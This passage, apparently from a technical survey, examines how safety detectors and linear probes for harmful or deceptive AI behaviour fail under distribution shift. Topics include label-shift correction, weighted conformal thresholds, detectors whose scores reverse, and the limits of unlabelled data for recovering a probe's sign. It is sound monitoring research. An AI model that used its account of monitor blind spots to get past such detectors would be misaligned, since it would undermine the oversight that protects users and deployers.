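Rogan and Gladen published this estimator for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. Suppose a detector had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on source data, and now flags 12.5% of traffic. The estimated harmful share is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

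Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of classes. Their confusion matrix C records, for each pair of classes i and j, the share of source cases that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. If μ lists the shares of target cases assigned to each class, the ratios of new to old class shares are

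w = C⁻¹μ.

The method needs label shift, source examples of every target class, and an invertible C. For a two-class detector, C is invertible if both classes occur in the source data and the true and false positive rates differ. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the formula uses only its measured error rates.

Those rates have to be very accurate when harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate shifts the estimated share of harmful messages by about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the true share. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives confidence regions for the ratios, which a deployer could use to see how large this uncertainty is.

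#### When the error rates have changed too

In the table, the deployer always uses the source rates of 0.80 and 0.05, whatever the true ones are.

| Actual TPR and FPR | Actual harmful share | Alarm rate | Estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.05 | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.90 and 0.12 | 1% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.01 and 0.05 (reversed) | 10% | 4.6% | −0.5%, treated as 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 (reversed) | 50% | 3.0% | −2.7%, treated as 0 |

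In the second row, scores have risen and the detector flags more traffic of every kind. The estimate is ten times too high, and the alarm rate is almost the same as in the first row. If the detector's scores are reversed, the estimate is zero however many attacks arrive, so the traffic looks safe.

A negative estimate suggests that something other than label shift has occurred, because label shift alone cannot lower the alarm rate below the false positive rate. But if 10% of traffic is harmful, the deployer would need about 11,000 messages to distinguish an alarm rate of 4.6% from one of 5%. A general fall in scores would also produce a negative estimate, so the deployer could not conclude from it that the polarity had reversed.

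In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model graded the conversations of an agent that takes food orders. Its pass-or-fail gate raised no alarms in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects. With an alarm rate of zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less for any false positive rate. The gate had missed the defects rather than ranked them backwards, but the estimate is the same in both cases.

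Smaller mismatches can also make the correction wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that this happens when the error rates come from a convenient validation set and the labeller makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content.

Comparing estimates from several thresholds is a partial check on the label-shift assumption. Under label shift, every threshold should give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean 2 for harmful ones. If all the traffic is harmless but every score has risen by 1, the estimated harmful share is 50% at a threshold of 1 and 23% at a threshold of 2.33. This disagreement shows that something other than the class shares has changed.

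#### Estimating the share from probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the detector's probabilities instead of its alarms. Their method is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the class shares:

1. Take the harmful share in the training data, π₀, as the first guess for π.
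2. Correct each case's probability of harm p to

   p′ = (π/π₀)·p / [(π/π₀)·p + ((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))·(1 − p)].

3. Use the average of p′ as the new guess for π, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets in which one class made up only 10%. EM estimated that share at 14.7%, while the confusion matrix method estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. The confusion matrix estimate may have been further off because they measured the matrix on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data.

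EM depends more on good probabilities than the confusion-matrix method does. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared EM with a regularised version of that method on a ten-class image dataset with extreme label shift. With 1,000 validation images and no calibration, the mean squared error in the class ratios was 0.020 for EM and 0.006 for the confusion matrix. After the best-known correction for biased probabilities, the errors were 0.005 for EM and 0.007 for the confusion matrix. EM has no protection against a broken assumption either. It would converge to a harmful share of 50% in the all-harmless example above, and to zero for the reversed detector.

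To use quantile transfer after a model update, the deployer needs to know whether the harmful share of traffic has changed. Neither estimator can determine this from the new model's outputs, because the update may have changed the error rates and probabilities that the estimators rely on. If the old model is still available, the deployer could estimate the share by running the new traffic through it.

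#### What the correction does to decisions

Correcting for a new share of harmful cases adds the same constant to every case's log-odds. This keeps the ranking the same but changes the score at which the probability reaches 0.5. In the worked example with balanced training data, that cutoff is a score of 1, where the detector catches 84% of harmful cases and flags 16% of harmless ones. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, the corrected cutoff is 3.3, where the detector flags 0.05% of harmless cases but catches only 10% of harmful ones.

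The corrected probabilities are accurate, and the new cutoff gives the fewest errors overall, but it makes a poor safety alarm because it gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere saw a similar effect under extreme shift, where the correction slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered the average detection rate across classes. A deployer who wants a fixed false positive rate should keep the original threshold on the raw score, since label shift does not change that rate.

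Temperature scaling divides the log-odds s by a positive number τ, which does not change which cases fall above a 0.5 cutoff. The new probability, σ(s/τ), is at least 0.5 exactly when s/τ is at least 0, and dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of s. With τ = 2, for example, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.12 becomes 0.27. A deployer using this cutoff would therefore see the same false alarms as before. With a cutoff of 0.9, the same scaling raises the log-odds needed to flag a case from 2.2 to 4.4. Without target labels, the deployer has to fit τ on source data, and that value may be wrong for the target.

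### When the mix of inputs changes

Shimodaira proposed a correction for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each source example receives the weight

w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x),

which says how much more common that input is in the target. The average target loss is then approximately (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n labelled source examples, where ℓ is the loss on one example.

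Suppose a company's 1,000 harmless calibration prompts include 20 about computer security. The detector flags 4 of those 20 and 6 of the other 980, so its false positive rate is 1%. The company then opens its chatbot to security engineers, and a fifth of harmless prompts are now about security. To match the new mix, the company weights each security prompt by 10 and each other prompt by 0.82, which gives a weighted false positive rate of 4.5%. It can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 1%, without labelling any new prompts.

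Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses a common rule for the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². By this rule, the 1,000 weighted prompts in the example are about as informative as 377 unweighted ones. Even 377 overstates the information behind the estimate that matters, which depends mostly on four alarms among 20 prompts.

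#### Overlap between the domains

Reweighting could not have corrected the rate if the calibration set had contained no security prompts. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) formalizes this requirement as overlap, meaning the source must cover every region where target inputs occur. Thin coverage is also a problem. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a classifier trained on weighted data converges only if the expected squared weight is finite.

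The overlap assumption is harder to satisfy when inputs have thousands of dimensions, because many small differences add up. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that if overlap stays above a fixed level as dimensions are added, no classifier can learn to tell the two groups apart with certainty. A classifier that separates source activations from target activations almost perfectly is therefore a sign that weighting will fail. Computing the weights from the text instead doesn't help after a model update, because the prompts are unchanged and every weight is 1.

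Developers usually estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. If p̂ is its estimated probability that an input comes from the target, and the two samples are equally large, the weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that these estimates become unstable where source data are sparse. For example, a change in p̂ from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199.

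#### Weighted conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* sets thresholds from the ranks of calibration scores and guarantees an average error rate if new cases come from the same distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues extend it to covariate shift by weighting those ranks. For a detector, the rule is to flag a prompt with score s and weight w only if

(w + Σ wᵢ over harmless calibration prompts with sᵢ ≥ s)/(w + Σ wᵢ over all of them) ≤ α,

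where α is the target false positive rate.

The method was tested on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Under an artificial shift, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more across random splits of the data, and they used the true weights, which a deployer would not know.

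The guarantee can disable a safety alarm for some prompts, because the rule never flags a prompt whose own weight is more than a share α of the total, whatever its score. In the example with a target of 1%, a security prompt of weight 10 triggers an alarm only if it scores above all 1,000 calibration prompts. If the share of security prompts rose from 20% to 21%, no security prompt could trigger one. The false positive rate would stay within its limit because the detector no longer flagged any security prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates the weights from text embeddings, describes the equivalent problem for prediction sets. With a large shift and few calibration cases, a set can grow to include every possible output.

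Several recent papers try to make weighted conformal prediction more robust. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights and compensates with a slightly stricter target. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound the true risk in terms of the error in the estimated weights and any change in the relation between input and label. Practical results are mixed. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) perturbs features of network traffic that an attacker can control. In its tests, the method did not restore the intended coverage and became unstable under severe shift.

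A deployer who does not trust the weights can use a cruder bound. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing filters, shows that the false positive rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the security example, ε is 0.18, so the bound is 19%, while the actual rate is 4.5%.

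#### Refitting with weights

Weighting can also correct a probe's direction, and even its sign, if the developer kept the labelled source data. In Jayabahu's game, for example, a model tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, and a probe trained almost entirely on ally trials ranks rival trials backwards. If 20 of 1,000 labelled source trials involved rivals and the target contained only rivals, the weights would be 50 for those 20 trials and 0 for the rest. The refitted probe would have the right sign for rivals, but only 20 examples to learn from. If the source had no rival trials, as in the original experiment, weighting could not help because the source and target would not overlap.

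In the earlier example with a harm feature and a format feature, however, the relation between format and harm reverses in the target domain, so the same activation implies a different chance of harm there. Importance weighting would then fit the source domain's relation more closely, even though that relation is wrong for the target.

### Matching the two sets of activations

Feature matching transforms the activations until source and target look alike, in the hope that a classifier for one will work on the other. The simplest version applies to networks with *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. Developers recompute both numbers on unlabelled target data. The same step for a linear probe is restandardisation, which Shire and Kim found usually raised the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

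Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, distinguish statistical methods such as Deep CORAL from adversarial ones such as DANN and ADDA. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, also matches how features vary together. With means μ_s and μ_t and covariance matrices C_s and C_t for source and target, a frozen probe can use the activations

h̃ = μ_s + C_s^(1/2)·C_t^(−1/2)·(h − μ_t).

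Adversarial methods train a second network, the discriminator, to predict which domain an activation came from. They then train the feature extractor to make the discriminator fail, so they can match more than the domains' means and covariances.

None of these methods uses target labels, so each can align harmful cases in one domain with harmless cases in the other. Suppose that half of the cases in both domains are harmful, with scores averaging 2 in the source and −2 in the target, while harmless scores average 0 in both. Adding 2 to every target score makes the two overall score distributions identical, but harmless target cases now average 2 and harmful ones 0. At the old threshold of 2.33, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 37%, and the detection rate is only 1%. The overall alarm rate is 19%, the same as in the source, so a deployer who monitors that rate would think the adjustment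 had worked.

CORAL does little better in the example with two features. When the format difference changes from 2 to −2 and both domains are balanced, it raises the old probe's AUROC only from 0.17 to 0.24. The covariances show that the features now vary together differently, but not which end of that variation is harmful.

Matching whole distributions could correct reversed scores if harmful cases were an equally small minority in both domains, because the minority in one domain would then match the minority in the other. Safety data seldom meet this condition. If half of the source cases are harmful but only 1% of the target cases are, a perfect match must align harmless cases, making up at least 49% of the target traffic, with harmful source cases.

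Even under covariate shift, adaptation can fail when the source and target distributions are similar. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the domains are nearly indistinguishable by a standard divergence measure, yet the best source classifier fails completely on the target. Success also depends on whether a single classifier can work well in both domains, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this generally cannot be checked without target labels.

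Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found that a model can have a good average result and still fail completely on one class. They tested Conf-OT, which realigns a model's scores across domains without target labels, on three image classifiers moved from photographs to sketches. Each classifier returned a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Realignment raised the overall rate from about 86% to 89–90%, but the rate for the worst class stayed at zero. Only target labels for every class substantially improved the worst results. A safety detector could likewise have a normal average error rate while missing one kind of attack entirely.

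### Letting the detector label its own data

In *self-training*, a detector labels the target cases it is most confident about, and the developer retrains it on those labels. This can help if the detector is already mostly right and the target cases form two distinct groups, because retraining tends to move the boundary into the gap between them. That gap may be hard to find when only 1% of traffic is harmful.

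Self-training reinforces a reversed detector. In the balanced example with harmful scores around −2, a cutoff at 1 labels 16% of the harmless cases as harmful, but only 0.1% of the harmful ones. More than 99% of the cases labeled harmful for retraining are therefore harmless. The old direction already separates these labels perfectly, so retraining a linear probe on them does not favor reversing its sign.

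*Entropy minimisation* adjusts a classifier on unlabelled data so that its predictions become more confident. For a probability of harm p, the quantity it reduces is

H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

The entropy H is the same for p and 1 − p, so it doesn't indicate which class is which. Each step of minimizing H pushes a probability of 0.6 towards 1 and one of 0.4 towards 0, even if both are on the wrong side. If the probabilities were accurate, making them more extreme harms their calibration. Lowering the probe's constant b until every probability is close to 0 also brings the entropy close to its minimum, but the probe then raises no alarms.

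Mao and colleagues use a form of entropy minimisation for a classifier that predicts from images whether a robot will stay safe, such as whether a racing car will stay on the track. They report high accuracy and far fewer false positives under distribution shift. They are mainly concerned with forecast images that drift away from the training images. A classifier can lose accuracy on such images and still be right more often than wrong, and entropy minimisation has a chance of working only when that is the case.

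### Estimating accuracy without labels

A deployer may only want to know whether a detector still works in a new domain. One option is *average thresholded confidence*, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The deployer measures the detector's error rate on labelled source data, then chooses a confidence threshold t so that the share of source cases below t equals that error rate. The share of target cases below t is the estimated target error rate.

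The method assumes that the number of low-confidence cases rises and falls with the number of errors, though the low-confidence cases don't have to be the wrong ones. Garg and colleagues compared the method's accuracy estimates with the true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source data. Average confidence, a simpler alternative, uses the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy.

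| Target data | Average thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Object classes with unfamiliar subtypes | 6.6–18.3 | 21.6–29.9 |

The estimates were thus least accurate for unfamiliar subtypes, which resemble the new kinds of attack that a safety detector faces.

Garg and colleagues also analyse a model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. Their method estimates accuracy correctly in this model even if the misleading feature reverses its relation to the label. Confidence is low only when the two features disagree, so a reversal increases both low-confidence cases and errors. But the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the target domain.

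The reversed detector in the worked example has no such warning sign. With balanced classes and a cutoff at 1, its source accuracy is 84%. After the harmful scores move to around −2, its true accuracy is 42%. Those scores are now far from the cutoff, so the detector classifies the harmful cases as harmless with high confidence. Average thresholded confidence estimates its accuracy at 92%, higher than before the move.

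Other estimators rely on different assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the class shares in its training data, and most of the estimates are within 0.1 of the true rate. Those shares are a poor reference for a safety probe if half of its training prompts are harmful but only one message in 1,000 is harmful in the traffic it monitors. An estimation error of 0.1 would also be far too large, because a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.001 on that traffic.

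## What unlabelled data cannot settle

Every label-free method in domain adaptation has to assume something about the shift, however good the algorithm, because a detector that works and one that ranks everything backwards can produce exactly the same unlabelled scores.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose half of the target traffic is harmful and the scores form two clusters, N(0,1) and N(2,1). The harmful cases are the upper cluster in world A and the lower cluster in world B. Harmful cases score higher in the labelled source data, so the detector has kept its polarity in A and reversed it in B. A deployer without target labels has the same source data and sees the same mixture of scores in both worlds, so they cannot tell whether the detector has reversed.

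Now take any rule that turns labelled source data and unlabelled target data into a new score g. It might keep the old score, flip it, or retrain a whole network. The rule receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same g. Let a be the AUROC of g in world A. World B contains the same cases with the labels swapped, so every pair that g orders correctly in A is in the wrong order in B, and ties count half in both. Therefore

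AUROC in world A + AUROC in world B = a + (1 − a) = 1.

Every rule has an average AUROC of 0.5 across worlds A and B. The original score, for instance, has an AUROC of 0.92 in A and 0.08 in B.

More unlabelled traffic does not help, because the argument holds even when the deployer knows the whole distribution. Randomizing the choice of sign does not help either, because a rule that picks the right sign with probability r in A picks it with probability 1 − r in B. Using full activations instead of scores leaves the same problem, with two clusters of vectors in place of two clusters of numbers.

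### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use the same kind of argument. Their learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and has to find a classifier that does nearly as well on the target as the best one in a given class H. They consider three assumptions:

- *Covariate shift*, as defined earlier.
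- *Similar inputs*: the distance d = 2·sup|Q(A) − P(A)| is small. Q and P are the source and target input distributions, and A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H can disagree.
- *A shared classifier*: some h in H has a low total error over both domains. The lowest such total is called λ.

Covariate shift does not guarantee low error on the target, even when combined with a shared classifier or with similar inputs. For each combination, the theorems give a source and a target with the following property. For any learner and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions and leaves the learner with an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

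The theorem that drops the assumption of similar inputs applies only if, on some region, the sets that classifiers in H label positive are nested and there are more than two of them, as with score thresholds. The theorem that drops the assumption of a shared classifier applies only if H is much less flexible than the number of possible inputs would allow, as is true of linear probes. Together, these two assumptions are enough for even ordinary training on source data to work, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

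The proof for similar inputs places the source cases on odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target cases on the even-numbered points between them. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's error rates under these two labellings add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. Covariate shift holds under both labellings because no point occurs in both domains. Safety policies create much the same situation, since a fixed policy gives a prompt the same label wherever it appears, but new users seldom send the exact prompts that developers labelled.

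Importance weighting can also make a classifier wrong on every target input. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers chosen for convenience, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are positive except between 0.7 and 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9, and the classifier must call everything below some cutoff positive. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, so the classifier calls every target input negative. Weighting counts only the source inputs above 0.9, which moves the cutoff to 1, so the classifier calls every target input positive. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target inputs are positive, but raises it from zero to 100% if their labels have flipped. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

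### Estimating accuracy is no easier

Garg and colleagues prove that estimating a detector's accuracy in a new domain without target labels is generally as hard as finding the best classifier for that domain. Suppose the deployer knows the full source distribution, including labels, and the full distribution of target inputs. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines the probability of harm for each target input. If two sets of probabilities remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the deployer cannot tell from the data which is correct.

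Even the choice between two standard assumptions can matter a lot. In the worked example with balanced source data and a threshold of 2.33, suppose that 90% of target scores follow N(0,1) and 10% follow N(2,1).

| Assumption | Harmful share of target | Detection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 10% | 37% | 7% |
| Covariate shift | 28% | 16% | 24% |

Both rows fit the source labels and the target scores perfectly. Under covariate shift, a score of 0 keeps the 12% chance of harm it had in the source, so much of the harm is in the large lower cluster. With a cutoff of 1, halfway between the clusters, both assumptions give an error rate of 16%, so Garg and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier.

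### When labels only have to name the clusters

In the 1990s, Castelli and Cover studied how much labels reduce classification error when unlabelled data are unlimited. They assumed that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same mixture of two components, one per class, and that the mixture can be separated in only one way. Without labels the error is ½, because the data don't show which component belongs to which class. One label lowers it to 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest achievable error, and further labels reduce the remaining excess over R exponentially.

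In the balanced example R is 16%, so one label brings the error to 27%. With n labels, the chance of naming the clusters the wrong way round is Φ(−√n), which is 4% for three labels and about 1% for five. Labelled harmless examples work as well as harmful ones, because identifying either cluster also identifies the other.

These small numbers depend on the clusters corresponding to harm. If the clusters correspond to format or topic instead, a few labels will give them misleading names.

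### Probes that find an axis but not its sign

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) finds a direction for truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, append "Yes" and "No" to each question to make a pair of statements, x⁺ and x⁻, one true and one false. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the word itself does not separate them, and train a linear probe with a sigmoid output p to minimise the average of

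[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both.

Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and constant turns every p into 1 − p. The squared difference stays the same, and so does the other term if the probabilities add up to 1. A truth probe and a falsehood probe therefore fit equally well.

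CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues tried both signs on each test set and kept the more accurate one. With 400 test questions, this would raise a useless probe's average accuracy only from 50% to about 52%, so it hardly inflates the main result. But it means their tests of transfer between datasets could not have revealed a reversal.

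They suggest a way to find the sign, in principle, without labels. If two statements fall into different clusters, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The cluster that contains the joined statement is the false one. This is consistent with the symmetry argument because swapping true and false would make "and" behave like "or", and the researcher knows which word was used. A similar test might work for harm, since a prompt that combines a harmful request with a harmless one is harmful. It would fail if the probe responded to the length of the combined prompt or averaged its two parts.

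#### The axis can be wrong too

CCS also assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left after the normalisation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that another feature may be more prominent.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) takes pairs of true and false statements that differ in one word, computes the difference dᵢ between each pair's activations, and finds the unit vector v that maximises Σ(v·dᵢ)². Swapping the labels in a pair only changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, so the axis does not depend on the labels. But −v gives the same sum as v, so choosing the sign still takes one bit of label information.

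When the pairs from Qwen2.5-1.5B included both affirmative and negated sentences, the main axis had a cosine of 0.959 with Bürger and colleagues' polarity-dependent direction but only 0.157 with the general truth direction. In the same model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so a sign chosen on affirmative statements would have been wrong for negated ones. The two-direction model predicts both results when the polarity-dependent direction is the longer one.

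#### Consistency does not identify the harmful side

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They append "Yes" and "No" to both statements and measure whether the four probabilities are consistent. Their *contradiction index* is

p(safe, Yes)·p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No)·p(harmful, No),

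which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Another measure, *polar consistency*, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other.

These measures respond to meaning to some extent. In larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.322, while rephrasing the pairs changed it by 0.073. But neither measure identifies which side is harmful. In a simulated example from Sadiekh and colleagues, the contradiction index is 0.17 for a model that believes the safe statements and 0.20 for one that believes the harmful ones, and polar consistency is 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. The researchers can tell the two models apart only because they wrote the pairs and know which statement in each is safe.

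### Information that breaks the tie

To tell apart two explanations that fit the same unlabelled data, a deployer needs a fact that is true under only one of them. Most such facts involve labels, though often ones that are easy to collect.

**A trusted benign set** contains labels for one class. If P is the distribution of traffic scores, P₀ that of harmless scores and π the harmful share, the harmful scores must follow

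P₁ = (P − (1 − π)P₀)/π.

Any traffic left after subtracting the harmless part is harmful, and its position on the score scale shows whether the detector's scores are reversed. In the worked example with 1% harmful traffic, the alarm rate is 1.36%, compared with 1% on harmless prompts, and detecting the difference takes about 2,900 messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the alarm rate is 1.04% and the deployer needs about 290,000 messages. The bigger problem is that the benign set has to match the harmless traffic almost exactly. Even the gap in alarm rates between WildChat and a similar public collection would be much larger than an excess of 0.04 percentage points.

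Chen and colleagues avoid the subtraction by assuming that harmful text looks unusual. Their two main detectors, trained only on harmless text, had AUROCs from 0.762 to 0.937 on six models, while a probe trained with labels scored 0.972 to 0.993. The assumption fixes the sign in advance, but it also means that unfamiliar harmless text could push the AUROC below 0.5.

Assuming that harm is rare requires no labelled cases, although the belief usually comes from earlier reviews. This assumption rules out a complete swap of the labels, which would change the harmful share from π to 1 − π, but it does not establish whether high or low scores indicate harm. Suppose 98% of scores follow N(0,1), 1% follow N(2,1) and 1% follow N(−2,1). Either small cluster could be attacks and the other an uncommon harmless use. The assumption can also mislead during a wave of attacks, when harm may no longer be the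 minority.

When harmful inputs are rare, a deployer who doesn't know whether they score high or low can raise an alarm at both ends. If harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful ones average either 2 or −2, alarms above 2.58 and below −2.58 keep the false positive rate at 1% and detect 28% of harmful inputs whichever sign is right, compared with 37% for a deployer who knows the sign. Alarms at both ends would not help in the balanced two-cluster example.

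Stored harmful prompts are labelled data, but the deployer can rerun them after every model update without new labels. Together with harmless prompts, they show whether the detector's score is reversed, given the pair counts calculated earlier. However, they can give false reassurance when the task changes. In Jayabahu's game, stored ally trials would have shown the correct sign while rival trials had an AUROC of 0.006.

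**Synthetic contrast pairs** are labelled too, because whoever writes a pair knows which half is harmful. Vicidomini separates writing the pairs, fitting the axis and choosing its sign, and only the fitting needs no labels. The resulting sign is valid for text like the pairs, but the negated statements show that a small change in the text can make it wrong.

**A second detector** can supply the sign if its errors are independent of the first one's. Let S be the first detector's score and B equal 1 when the second raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. If S and B are independent within each class, then

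Cov(S, B) = π(1 − π)·(TPR − FPR)·(μ₁ − μ₀),

where TPR and FPR are the second detector's rates and μ₁ and μ₀ are the first detector's mean scores for harmful and harmless cases. A negative covariance reveals a reversal, as long as the second detector has the right polarity. If both have reversed, the covariance is positive and everything looks normal. A third detector does not remove this ambiguity, because reversing all three leaves every covariance the same.

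Independence is also a demanding condition when harm is rare. With one harmful message in 1,000, class means 2 standard deviations apart, and a second detector with true and false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.05, the correlation between S and B is only 0.007. If both detectors tend to score the same harmless topics high, this could easily produce a larger correlation and hide a reversal.

A language model can serve as the second detector. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) uses principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, to find directions of writing style. It adds each direction to a model's activations, generates text at both extremes, and has Llama-3-8B-Instruct name the style and identify which end has more of it. No one labels examples for this task, but Llama's training supplies the knowledge needed to choose the sign. Bajwa and Poesio's steering results suggest that, for deception,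 the generated text may also be a poor guide to the sign.

### Are real shifts milder than the theorems allow?

Impossibility theorems describe worst cases, and many real shifts are much milder. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But they also describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably help and most of the large sample needed can be unlabelled.

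For the sign, the objection comes down to how likely a reversal is. Suppose a deployer believes that the polarity has survived with probability r. Both worlds produce the same unlabelled data with the same probability, so by Bayes' rule r stays the same however much traffic the deployer collects. The expected AUROC from keeping the old sign is

r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − a).

With a = 0.92, this is 0.91 if r is 99% and 0.75 if r is 80%. Evidence for a high r has to come from labelled tests of similar shifts.

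That evidence is good for many model updates. Neither Shire's main results nor Kim and Tsatsos's show a probe reversed by the public updates they tested. Because an update leaves the prompts unchanged, a deployer who still has the old model can pair each new activation with an old one whose polarity is known. Realignment uses these pairs to carry information from the old labels over to the new model. Reinforcement learning deserves more caution, given the fall below chance that Taufeeque and colleagues measured.

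A new task has no such pairs, and detectors have a worse record on new tasks. A fifth of Al Zami and colleagues' transfers between lie datasets had AUROCs below 0.5. Some of these may reflect a loss of ranking ability rather than true reversals, and six datasets are too few to estimate a general rate. Still, someone deploying a detector on a new kind of deception has little basis for assuming that r is close to 1.
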